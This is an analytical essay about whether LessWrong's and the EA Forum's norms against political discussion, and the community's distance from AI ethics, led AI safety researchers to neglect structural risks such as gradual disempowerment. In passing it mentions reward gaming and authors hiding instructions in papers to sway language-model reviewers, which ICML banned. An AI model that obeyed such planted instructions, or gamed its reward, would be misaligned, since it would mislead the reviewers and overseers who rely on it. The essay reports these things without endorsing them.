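# Avoidance of politics and distance from AI ethics in the rationalist AI safety community

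## The two research communities and the claim about what they missed

The rationalist community consists of the people and institutions around LessWrong, an online forum for improving human reasoning. People there worried early on that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and much of AI safety grew out of the community. AI safety here means the research community concerned mainly with catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, where existential harm is human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Rationalists have long been wary of political argument on their forums, and many have kept their distance from academic AI ethics. According to the discouragement claim, these two habits led AI safety researchers to do less work than they otherwise would have on harms that come from markets, institutions and the distribution of power. Several of the claim's proponents are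 insiders.

### From LessWrong to AI safety

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog launched in November 2006. According to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his blog essays as its first content. LessWrong's welcome page attributes the site's strong interest in AI partly to him and partly to the many members who concluded years ago that AI would matter enormously for the future. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) to his work.

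Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, supplied much of the money and many of the people. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is perhaps the best-known funder with ties to the movement. Between January 2024 and the publication of the Transformer article it put more than $205 million into groups working on "navigating transformative AI". (It is also the main funder of Transformer.)

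The LessWrong team opened a second site in October 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described it as a hub for technical alignment research. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, but few people can post to the Forum directly. Its *Welcome & FAQ!* says that 50 to 100 people could post without review in 2021, and that a job in alignment was not enough to qualify. During the test phase, the team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see each of eight kinds of content. New theoretical work on alignment scored highest, at 4.4 out of 5, and none of the eight kinds was about politics, economics or institutions. This shows little, since the team had built the site for technical work. One of the Forum's most upvoted posts, Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", does describe a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society ever better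 at getting whatever it can measure.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that these overlapping circles have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold it together. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other fields in depth, so their study supports the view that the community is cohesive but does not show how far that cohesion affected its choice of topics.

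Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, trace the technical agenda to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned philosophical worries about superintelligence into five research problems. These were avoiding harmful side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, supervising systems whose work is hard to check, exploring safely, and staying reliable when conditions differ from those in training. All five concern how an AI system behaves, and none concerns the firm that deploys it or that firm's competitors.

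### Sociotechnical AI ethics

Sociotechnical AI ethics studies AI together with the institutions, labour and power relations around it, so firms, workers and governments are central to the field. Much of this scholarship appears at two annual conferences. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) held its ninth annual meeting in Montréal in June 2026. It draws scholars from computer science, law, the social sciences and the humanities, according to the UT Austin School of Information (2026). The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) has met every year since 2018, according to AAAI, the AI association that co-sponsors it.

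Both FAccT and AIES explicitly ask for work on power. FAccT's 2027 call for papers has a focus area headed "Power and practice" and lists labour and economic impacts among its topics. AIES invited papers on "Power, Governance, and Political Economy" in 2026. FAccT's organisers welcome sociotechnical approaches to AI safety but rule out work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". A strict reviewer could apply that phrase to much of the writing about AI systems that don't exist yet.

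In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to where people usually draw the line between the fields. They argue that if AI safety means reducing the harm AI does, it clearly includes research on distortions of democracy and private concentrations of power. People often treat such research as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

### Structural failure, with three cases

A structural failure is harm that arises from incentives and institutions without any single AI system or person aiming at it. The idea owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed a structural perspective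 for the many situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. Both men worked with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which the AI Alignment Forum counted among the institutional supporters of alignment research, so AI safety researchers did not have to take the concept from a hostile discipline.

Some safety researchers take the word "structural" to imply more. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the word suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. A definition based on people's aims is broader, because people can be badly at fault for a structural failure they never wanted.

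A failure driven by market pressure shows why the wider definition is useful. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have removed these pressures, though one can also blame the engineers.

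Institutional erosion is slower, as an institution keeps its outward forms but loses the ability to do its job. Peer review in computer science is a small example. Reviewing is obligatory, hard and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice and also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to win a favourable review from a language model. Reviewers save some time and every paper still gets its reviews, but readers have less reason to believe that a competent person checked a published paper.

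The critics say the third neglected topic is political economy, the study of how ownership, markets and state power shape one another and determine who gains. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on research about a well-known case, the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its citizens. Without taxation, citizens engage less in politics and the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal, so the public can lose its influence over the state without anyone plotting against it.

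### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could make every state less dependent on its people, as oil has done to some, and have a similar effect on economies and cultures. They say these systems now serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They attribute this partly to deliberate control, since people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy, but more to the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. They argue that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

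In the US economy, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Firms supply what people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI does that work better or more cheaply, by default most of the money stops going to workers, and household spending falls with wages. Firms that insist on close human oversight become less competitive than firms that delegate to AI. Workers and employers who expect automation also invest less in human skills, which makes automation come sooner.

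States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and each role has given them some leverage. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials can use discretion in how they apply a law. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could weaken each kind of leverage by producing the taxable income, automating police and armies, and drafting and interpreting the law. Better surveillance would also let a government stop protests before they could put pressure on it.

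Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on an evolutionary view, which they offer as one way among others of understanding culture. Ideas and practices have always needed human hosts to spread. Those that helped their hosts tended to do well, and those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which roughly limited how much harm an ideology could do. Once AI systems can create, select and pass on culture themselves, that limit weakens, because an ideology could survive without a thriving human population.

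Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems works equally well in the harmful direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades turning economic power into influence over both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also cause trouble in another. If a government taxed the profits of AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could buy things again, but they would depend on the state at a time when it depends less on them. The same incentives also act on all three systems at once, since companies gain by resisting regulation, states compete with one another over AI, and individuals find AI systems useful or even good company.

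At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to secure their own survival. Kulveit and colleagues therefore class it as an existential catastrophe. It could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its user asks, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

The argument depends on two large premises. AI has to become a better substitute for people in nearly every role, and human usefulness has to have been the main reason institutions stayed responsive, more than rights, moral conviction or the ownership of property. Scholars outside AI safety had studied that historical premise for decades. Rentier states lend it some support, but they test it only partially because they still staff their ministries and armies with people. Rising wages early on would not refute the argument,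 because in the paper's simplified model wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. Critics have since challenged the argument's mechanisms, for example in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

### The discouragement claim in four links

To reduce the danger, Kulveit and colleagues write, researchers will probably need economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies and institutional theory, among other fields. Critics of the rationalist community say that its habits kept much of this learning out. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch put a version of the charge to LessWrong's own readers. Critch (2021), in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, wrote that the EA and rationality communities had become "systematically biased" to ignore power dynamics, and he suggested an aversion to politics as one cause. In the comments he added that he was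 more confident of the weakness than of any particular story about how it arose. That is a good reason to take the causal story apart:

1. Forum norms reduced political talk.
2. The restraint spread from partisan quarrels to the analysis of power.
3. Mistrust of AI ethics cut the community off from scholarship that had such analysis.
4. AI safety researchers therefore did less work on structural failure than they would otherwise have done.

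Written rules against political posts would only partly support the first link, because they show what moderators wanted rather than what members did. It would be better evidence if politics made up a smaller share of discussion than on similar forums, or if that share fell after a rule was introduced. The link would fail if members kept discussing politics or moved those conversations to personal blogs. It would also weaken if the forums had attracted people who already didn't want to discuss politics.

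Posts with no party content, such as those on corporate lobbying or who owns computing power, are a good test of whether avoidance of political quarrels spread to political analysis. The link gains support if moderators or readers treated such posts as "politics", or if writers reported that they had dropped these subjects for fear of the reaction. Well-received studies of power on the same forums count against it. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, argues that people lose leverage once nobody needs their work, and that rulers used to need soldiers who could refuse and officials who could stall. One post is limited evidence, and its date and reception matter. Christiano offered a broader counterexample in his reply to Critch. He guessed that 10 to 20 per cent of the EA and rationalist communities' work concerned situations with several AI systems or several parties, against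 under 2 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference. But much of what he counted was game theory and bargaining, which a person can study without looking at a real government or firm.

Mistrust of AI ethics is partly a separate explanation for the same result, because it could have deprived the safety community of useful work even if the community's forums had welcomed politics. Evidence for it would include rare citations between the two fields and dismissals by people who had not read the work they dismissed. The strongest evidence would be safety researchers rediscovering results that AI ethics researchers had already published. Frequent citation and joint work would count against this explanation, as would signs that safety researchers got the same analysis elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, cites political scientists and sociologists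 on taxation, consent and the state. Even a wide gap between the fields would not show which side had caused it, since FAccT has a rule against hypothetical concerns.

The final link, between the forums' norms and the lack of structural research, is the hardest to test because it concerns work that nobody did. Complaints of neglect are easy to find. *What we're missing*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that structural risks are an overlooked part of AI safety. Such complaints can show that a gap exists without showing its cause. Testing the cause requires a comparison, ideally with researchers who shared the fear of catastrophe but had little contact with the forums. If they did markedly more structural work, that would support the link, as would accounts from people who could name a project they had abandoned because of the norms. If they did equally little, the norms were probably not the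 reason. Zwetsloot and Dafoe remarked in 2019 that social scientists, with notable exceptions especially in economics, had been slow to pay attention to AI, even though their disciplines have no taboo on politics. The size of the gap also depends on whose work one counts. On the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour, some of the missing research was appearing at FAccT all along, and the shortage is confined to the people who worried about catastrophe.

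## How LessWrong and the EA Forum limited political discussion

LessWrong's wariness of politics goes back to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short essay Yudkowsky published in February 2007, two years before he founded the site. He argued that humans evolved in conditions where a political quarrel could decide who got wealth, mates and allies, and where the losers might die, and that people who argue about the minimum wage today still behave as if that much were at stake. Once they have picked a side, he wrote, they treat arguments as soldiers, supporting all of their own and attacking all of the enemy's. Even people who weigh evidence fairly in their scientific work can stop doing so when an issue divides the parties. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for the evolutionary story, but being wary of politics requires only the weaker premise that most people reason worse about politics than about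 other things.

"Politics is the Mind-Killer" gives narrower advice than its title suggests. Writers making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from current politics, and those making a political point should use a historical example such as Louis XVI. Yudkowsky criticized a stock puzzle from AI research in which all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so the rules conflict over whether he is a pacifist. A nonpolitical pair of conflicting rules would teach the same lesson without making Republican students feel unwelcome. He had no objection to a post about banning evolution from schools, provided the author didn't blame the whole Republican Party. "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical," he wrote, but he called politics "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality, or discuss rationality", unless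 everyone present is already rational. Readers of a site devoted to reasoning could easily take this advice about how to teach reasoning as a rule about what to discuss.

Many readers took the essay as advice to avoid politics altogether. When LessWrong reran it in 2011, as *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*, the summary from the site's wiki introduced the advice on examples with "If you must talk about politics". In 2021 the moderator Raemon reposted the text as *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, because he thought the old title had obscured the contents. He wrote that people who had never read the essay, or had forgotten its details, remembered that politics was bad, and that LessWrong ended up with "a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". A commenter added that the slogan was also a polite way to discourage newcomers from discussing politics, since it was easier to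 tell them that politics kills minds than that they in particular weren't up to discussing it.

Readers could enforce the norm with their votes. In September 2012 a member posted "Let's talk about politics", which has a score of −25. A post from the next day about whether the US presidential election had any bearing on existential risk has a score of −16, although existential risk was one of the community's main concerns. Low scores can mean that the posts were weak, but members expected political posts to be downvoted. As late as June 2022, one asked how anybody could write about abortion policy on LessWrong without getting "super downvoted".

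### Frontpage and personal blog

When LessWrong relaunched in September 2017, its *Frontpage posting and commenting guidelines* listed "hot-button political issues" among the things to keep to a minimum, separate from things that were prohibited, such as harassment and spam. The team reasoned that political issues spread fast and crowd out other subjects, that plenty of people discuss them elsewhere, that strong feelings make agreement harder, and that the occasion is often a news item that will soon stop mattering. The team admitted that the category had no clear boundary and asked members to use their judgement. Members could write what they liked on their personal blogs, which LessWrong also hosts.

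LessWrong's moderators decide which posts move from a personal blog to the frontpage. According to the site's FAQ, a frontpage post must be broadly relevant to the site's interests, be "timeless" (not about recent events), and try to explain rather than persuade. Moderators generally keep divisive topics off the frontpage, and they have also considered whether the comments under a post were likely to meet the frontpage standard. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, a moderator compared the frontpage to a physics journal and stressed that the classification was not a judgment of quality. The moderator suggested that authors with a general theory and a contentious application publish the theory on the frontpage and the application on a personal blog.

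A post that stays on a personal blog loses most of its casual readers. The homepage's list of latest posts leaves it out by default, so a visitor has to tick a box, open the full archive, go to the author's profile or notice it in the feed of recent comments. Moderators are also unlikely to "curate" it, since they choose the roughly three posts they curate each week from the frontpage. In January 2025, curated posts were emailed to more than 30,000 subscribers, over half of whom typically opened them.

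Moderators sometimes hide comments on personal posts from the recent-comments feed when a discussion becomes particularly controversial, political or unproductive. The team said it did not oppose such discussions but did not want newcomers to see them first. In January 2020, at the start of a US election year, LessWrong's *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* warned that moderators might remove posts about the presidential election from the homepage, the comment feed and even the archive page. Readers would have to subscribe to an author to be sure of seeing that author's posts.

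These measures are much weaker than a ban, but they hid posts from more readers than the moderators intended. Raemon wrote in 2021 that even many long-term members didn't realise the site had posts they weren't seeing. When he suggested making the button for personal posts easier to find, one reader replied, "ooh, there's a 'show personal blogposts' button?"

Moderators also made exceptions for political posts when they thought the subject urgent enough. From December 2020 they regularly put Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly Covid updates on the frontpage, although Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, agreed that the updates "definitely" broke the guidelines. The updates were openly political, and one reader complained that they called for the end of the World Health Organization and described New York's mayor as the second-worst person. The moderators thought that many members lacked good information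 in an emergency and that Mowshowitz supplied it. The reader replied that the rules seemed to bind everyone except favoured members.

### The EA Forum's policy

The EA Forum has the same two classes of post and a more specific policy on politics. Its team wrote that partisan discussion polarises public forums and uses up a community's attention. The team did not ban any posts for being political, but said it would keep three kinds on personal blogs: posts for or against a candidate, posts that neutrally asked for opinions on a candidate (because the answers would amount to advocacy), and posts on policies with only a "tenuous connection" to the main EA causes, such as a candidate's position on gun rights.

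Other political posts could reach the frontpage. The team's examples were a scoring system for candidates in general and a campaign to increase Canadian development aid, which was directly relevant to a core cause. The team also reserved the right to make exceptions, for instance if a party that had pledged to destroy human civilisation was leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

A critic pointed out in the comments that there was no official list of main causes, and that people disagree about which policies are connected to them. Some people, for example, believe that animal exploitation cannot be separated from capitalism. They would see a proposal to change the economic system as an animal welfare proposal, but a moderator could easily find the connection tenuous. The policy therefore favours reforms that fit causes EA has already accepted over arguments that the problems those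 causes address have deeper economic roots.

The Forum applied the policy on the day of the 2024 US election. A member had argued that one presidential candidate was much better on five issues, including AI governance, nuclear war and pandemics, and urged Americans to vote accordingly. The post gained 23 points in about an hour. Moderators soon took it off the frontpage, and according to the author it then attracted less attention. In *Politics and the EA Forum* (2024), the author asked for a justification. JP Addison replied for the Forum by quoting the policy. Other members called the policy inconsistent because long, bitter threads about misconduct in EA had stayed on the frontpage. One defender agreed that it was inconsistent and wanted the misconduct threads made less visible too. Another noted that EA has to work with whoever wins.

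### A dispute over "wokism", and Habryka's account

LessWrong's moderators sometimes disagreed about what their rule on politics was. Around the end of 2022 a member called Valentine asked why profit-seeking companies such as Disney had embraced "woke" politics when many customers disliked being lectured. One moderator put the post on the frontpage, and another, Raemon, moved it back. He explained in a public note that "highly divisive topics" still belonged on personal blogs under the published guidance, and that the site's tooltip still included an instruction to avoid political topics. Two other moderators, Habryka and Ruby Bloom, now leaned towards allowing politics on the frontpage if it was timeless. Habryka apparently thought he had always intended this, and that the wording had changed as it passed from person to person. Raemon saw the appeal of the timelessness rule but thought "avoid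 politics" was too important in practice to give up. He also argued that the team should announce any change of rules before making it.

In this case the disagreement made no difference, because Habryka didn't find the post very timeless either. Raemon told Valentine that a timeless version would explain why the question would still matter in a decade.

The comments contain evidence for both sides. Much of the thread was about incentives. Commenters suggested that anti-discrimination law made corporate training a cheap defence against lawsuits, that executives did not personally bear the cost of lost profits, and that companies promoted the cause to distract from activism that would cost them more. The rule made this amateur political economy harder to find. But commenters also quarrelled. One told Valentine that the question revealed a bias, and another suspected a hidden plan to act on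 the answers, then apologised. Raemon thought that frontpage exposure had drawn in newcomers who made the discussion worse.

Habryka later wrote that LessWrong under his management had "discouraged U.S. politics content for many years". His comment dates from late January 2026, judging by dated replies to it. He said the team had stopped discouraging such content "around 4-5 years ago", as politics became more relevant to many members' goals, but political posts still could not go on the frontpage unless their writers tried hard to keep them timeless and non-partisan. By his account, the change came in about 2021, before the dispute over Valentine's post. Since members had been free to write about politics on personal blogs from 2017, the change was probably more in the moderators' attitude than in any written rule. One member replied that the position would be tricky to reverse after the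 better part of two decades of warnings.

### Arguments for and against the norm

LessWrong's election notice contains the fullest defence of the norm. It begins with how political examples damage a discussion. If someone argues that political factions often divide over facts rather than values, and uses real parties as the example, readers start arguing about which party is right, or which one LessWrong belongs to. They can consider the idea itself if the example is two invented factions that disagree about whether vanilla causes cancer.

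The notice's larger concern was how political discussion would change who joined and who left. According to the notice, people who care only about rationality attract some who care 80 per cent about rationality and 20 per cent about politics. If those people discuss politics with one another, they attract others whose split is 60 to 40, and so on. Meanwhile, members who dislike politics or fear for their reputations leave or face harassment. In the 2026 thread, a commenter described a partisan version of this process, in which a few supporters of one party leave, the remaining members feel freer to attack that party, and more of its supporters leave, until zealots drown out everyone else.

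LessWrong never tested these predictions. Two commenters on the notice said they could not recall a political swarm on the site, which might mean that the danger was small or that the norm had prevented one. The best evidence that one urgent subject can crowd out others comes from Covid. Habryka recalled that in the spring of 2020 it became difficult to talk about anything else on LessWrong, and that the team got many complaints. He thought a focus on news was hard for an online community to escape and usually bad for intellectual progress. The Covid episode does not show that political discussion would also have driven good members away.

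Critics inside the community replied that avoidance had left members out of practice. Yudkowsky's essay implied that people should learn to reason on calm subjects before applying the skill to politics. A commenter under *Politics is the Mind-Killer* said this had worked for them at law school, on questions such as whether using a company car counts as income. But LessWrong did little to help members take the second step. Under the election notice, one commenter said that the site had encouraged an existing lack of interest in politics. Another asked the moderators to make political discussion safer instead of discouraging it, and wrote, "I already regret not learning more about it earlier."

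A moderator gave a similar account in a January 2026 post, *What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach / institution erosion / corruption?"*. The moderator and most of their rationalist colleagues had spent 15 years "mostly being pretty a-political", and now thought the state of American institutions might be among the top five problems to work on. Members had been discussing it in person and on private Slack channels, so when the subject reached LessWrong, the posts took for granted arguments that most readers had never seen. The moderator also found these private circles more one-sided than the forum. If that is right, the norm weakened the scrutiny that LessWrong exists to provide. However, the moderator rejected the idea that LessWrong never discussed politics, citing Covid, Ukraine and the first Trump administration.

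On the EA side, LintzA (2025) argued in *Politics is an EA blindspot* that silence about politics perpetuates itself. When nobody discusses politics publicly, nobody gets "social permission" to treat it as a priority, and institutions face no pressure to act. Members who defer to senior figures take those figures' silence as a judgement on whether politics matters. A reply to the post cited the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid, perhaps the largest event in global health this decade, and called the failure to foresee them "a clear, traceable mistake".

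This testimony is good evidence that the norms reduced public discussion of politics, because moderators and long-standing members were describing their own habits. It is weaker evidence that more discussion would have made anyone wiser, since people on many other forums argue about politics every day without noticeably improving at it.

### Posts on AI competition, labour and ownership

A rule against partisan quarrels need not restrict research on who owns AI companies or how automation affects wages. When the 2017 guidelines appeared, a commenter asked whether they allowed political discussion outside the controversial areas. Another suggested that posts on economics and voting systems were useful, but that a post about race, gender or Donald Trump would have to be exceptional. Someone who appeared to be on the site's team agreed. On the EA Forum, AI policy qualifies for the frontpage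 because it bears directly on a core cause. Moderators still moved the 2024 election post, which covered AI governance, because it endorsed a candidate.

The moderators' explanations described above concern elections, Covid, "wokism" and the community's own affairs. In them, the moderators never give AI competition, labour or ownership as a reason to keep a post off the frontpage. Members did publish on related subjects. A review of *The Captured Economy*, a book about how the rich use regulation to protect their incomes, appeared on LessWrong in December 2017, well before the change Habryka described. Critch's post on power dynamics, which links to Yudkowsky's essay, has 189 points. That score shows that readers found the post and liked it, but not how moderators classified it. Ruling out a less visible bias would require a year-by-year count of moderators' decisions on such posts.

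The written criteria probably affected the form of this work. An abstract model of why companies race to build AI is timeless and explanatory, so it easily fits the frontpage. An account of how one company lobbied against one bill is about recent events, and an argument that the public should own the largest AI systems is meant to persuade. A moderator could send either to a personal blog even without considering it partisan.

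## Whether avoiding partisan argument became avoiding the study of power

LessWrong's rules kept most readers from seeing discussion of elections and culture-war disputes. The discouragement claim holds only if avoiding these topics also made people less willing or able to study questions of power, such as who will control advanced AI and what rival companies and states will do to get it. Andrew Critch argued in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* that something like this had happened, and Paul Christiano replied at length that it mostly had not.

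Critch's subject was narrower than power in general. He wanted more work on "multi-principal/multi-agent" situations, where several powerful AI systems serve several parties whose interests differ, whereas alignment research usually starts with one AI system that serves one person or organisation. He had found LessWrong readers much harder to interest in these situations than ethically minded AI researchers outside the community. More than one reader had told him privately that the subject couldn't be important, because people who cared so much about good reasoning paid it little attention. Critch suspected a bias instead and listed possible causes, each with an "epistemic status", a note telling readers what kind of support a claim has. Some, such as the habit of beginning with the single-agent case and a tendency to ignore problems that nobody knows how to solve, have little to do with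 politics, but three others are related to it.

### Deliberate silence about whose values AI would serve

According to Critch, influential rationalists for a time deliberately avoided discussing AI as something people would compete over, and he sometimes did too. They feared that businesses and governments would start to worry about whose values powerful AI would serve and then fight about it, ideologically or physically. The caution made some sense while the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, produced a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI. Critch called the facts behind this part of his account "somewhat" publicly verifiable.

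His main evidence is a remark that Yudkowsky made in a semi-private group and let him publish. Yudkowsky recalled a vague sense of common purpose among people who thought about alignment before Elon Musk got involved. He called it a fragile equilibrium, which he had to defend "every time some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" ("Friendly AI" was his early name for AI that is good for humanity.) He held Musk a little responsible for destroying it, but conceded that someone with far less money might have destroyed it anyway, and that the chance of success may always have been practically zero.

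Musk helped found OpenAI, which was planned from the start partly as a rival to Google. Sam Altman wrote in an email to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Readers of Richard Ngo's 2026 series *What just happened?* discussed the email under its first post.

A commenter on Critch's post pointed to Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which describes an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how the AI was set up. The paper supports Critch's account because it shows the same worry in print and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But Yudkowsky wrote it three years before "Politics is the Mind-Killer", so his wish to keep conflict away from AI did not originate in LessWrong's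 rules about politics. He had also considered the question "Friendly to who?", and his answer was everyone. However, the design offered no way to predict how companies and governments would behave while somebody was trying to build it.

Critch was unsure whether the silence had ever achieved anything. He thought competition might have come regardless, and that rationalists may have been hubristic to think their writing mattered so much. Another commenter was harsher, writing that the importance of competition had been "blindingly obvious in 1995" and that trying to ignore it was not an innocent error. Critch thought the reason for silence was gone by 2021, because avoiding the subject on LessWrong would not make OpenAI and DeepMind merge, or undo what the American and Chinese governments had already said about the importance of AI.

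People can study privately what they choose not to publish, so strategic silence about competition between companies or states does not show that the leading figures who kept silent misunderstood that competition. The silence probably affected newcomers more, because they learned the field from public posts and would have found little there about it.

### Resistance to the question, and fear of one's own bias

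Critch drew his second explanation from his own years in graduate school. Between about 2010 and 2013 he often told other students that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and they would ask who gets to decide how safe it should be, or whose values a safe AI would serve. As he remembers it, these questions almost always led the conversation away from extinction and hardly ever towards how several parties might prevent it together. He built up a resistance to people who asked them. By 2015 he had begun to think that conflicts between parties would affect the risk of extinction, even at a technical level. When he said so to others who worried about extinction, they often seemed to show the same resistance to him.

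He labelled this as personal experience, probably shared by many readers. It is a believable account of how a reasonable response to evasion can become a habit. But it would apply equally to a forum with no norms about politics, because people learned to distrust a way of changing the subject.

The explanation that involves the forum's norms is that people fear their own bias. "Politics is the Mind-Killer" begins with a warning that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Critch acknowledged that Yudkowsky had not asked readers to be apolitical, but suggested that those who doubt their own judgement might avoid politics to protect it. Lack of practice could then make their judgement worse. A community with this habit would also tend to attract people who already disliked politics or found it difficult.

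Critch marked this argument "observation + speculation". To show how influential the essay was, he counted the posts that cited it and found 32 with a score of at least 32 each, a measure he modelled on the h-index used for researchers' citations. He also reported from personal experience that at least five people he respected in the community found it difficult to think about topics on which friends or co-workers disagreed with them.

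Neither piece of evidence shows that the essay reduced the study of power. A post may cite the essay to disagree with it or to repeat its limited advice about choosing examples. The five people had trouble with disagreement of any kind, which could include disagreement about mathematics or a colleague's research. Critch did not name anyone who had given up a project on power because of the essay. Of his three political explanations, he claimed the least support for the one closest to the discouragement claim.

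### Christiano's reply

Christiano objected that Critch had combined thinking about conflict with choosing actions for their effect on the balance of power. Thinking about conflict includes asking how AI systems that represent different people might bargain, and what everyone loses if they compete. In Christiano's view, rationalists and effective altruists did a great deal of this thinking but rarely chose actions for their effect on the balance of power.

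His evidence about the first was the rough estimate mentioned earlier, that situations with several AI systems or parties took up a far larger share of the community's work than of NeurIPS 2020. He counted game theory, bargaining, alignment schemes with several principals, procedures for reaching cooperative agreements, and AI designs that would let one organisation give assurances to another. He would have been surprised if any reasonable way of dividing up the community's work gave these topics less than 10 per cent. He also thought its members were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment. They had these interests despite an unusual belief in the community that power would be highly concentrated during the most important period of AI deployment. He mostly rejected that belief, which gives people who hold it less reason to study bargaining between several systems.

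Christiano agreed that the community spent less time on shifting the balance of power, which for him was a deliberate decision. He preferred work that benefits everybody, and above all work that reduces the chance that nobody gets what they want. He thought people in alignment constantly argued that conflicts between parties could stop anyone from aligning AI, but became resistant when somebody who raised the question of "who" seemed "eager to get started on the fighting". He similarly read "Politics is the Mind-Killer" as a warning that discouraged doing politics but still allowed people to think about how others' politics might destroy the world.

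His distinction helps in judging the claim about discouragement. Research on wages or the ownership of AI companies counts as thinking about conflict, because it need not take a side. Christiano said such thinking was plentiful, but none of the examples he listed resembles this research.

Another commenter searched LessWrong for "confidence-building measures" and found five mentions, two of them the commenter's own and two in bibliographies. These measures are steps that rivals take, well away from any likely battle line, to reassure each other. They were an important tool in the Cold War, and they suit Christiano's preference for mutual gain. One search for one phrase is weak evidence, since writers may have discussed the idea under other names, but it suggests that a community could think a lot about bargaining in the abstract and still know little about how governments have done it.

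### Critch's answer

Critch accepted that the community did better than the average AI researcher, but said this had never been his concern. He was comparing it with "the most influential elites shaping the future of humanity", meaning the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power. He thought the community was weak by that standard at both of the things Christiano had distinguished, and that it mostly looked down on people who had those skills. He was referring to the average LessWrong reader or alignment researcher, not to Christiano, who he knew thought about bargaining.

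Critch then suggested how avoiding political action could lead people to avoid political thought. In his account, many people in the community are very afraid of being manipulated. They experience deliberate attempts to shift power as manipulation, react with fear, anger or disgust, and after a while start to avoid thinking about how power works at all. Critch believed that the same fear also made people more committed to careful thinking, which improved their understanding of power. This would explain how the community could be ahead of AI researchers and still have a weakness. He proposed making the fear more proportionate and leaving room for writing about power, while remaining just as careful.

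Christiano found it very plausible that fear of manipulation puts people off trying to shift power, but "kind of a stretch" that it explains their neglect of the study of conflict. People who dislike doing something may also dislike discussing it, he wrote, but there was "certainly a missing link" in the argument. He also defended keeping alignment separate from arguments about who should have power, which in his experience derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of how conflict works did. Outside the community, people who wanted to discuss alignment were under growing social pressure to have those arguments instead. He didn't object to others having them, but he wanted to protect alignment as a separate project that might need substantial investment.

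Christiano's and Critch's comparisons are compatible, but neither settles whether the norms did harm. AI researchers are a low standard, because most of them study how to make systems work better and have no particular reason to write about rivalry. Almost any group of researchers would fall short of powerful executives and politicians. The harm depends on how much these same people would have studied power without the norms, which neither comparison comes close to measuring. Christiano guessed his percentages without a systematic count, and Critch relied largely on memory. Both agreed that the community was reluctant to try to shift the balance of power, and this is the best-supported point in the exchange because Christiano had no reason to invent it. Whether the reluctance spread to the study of power remains in dispute.

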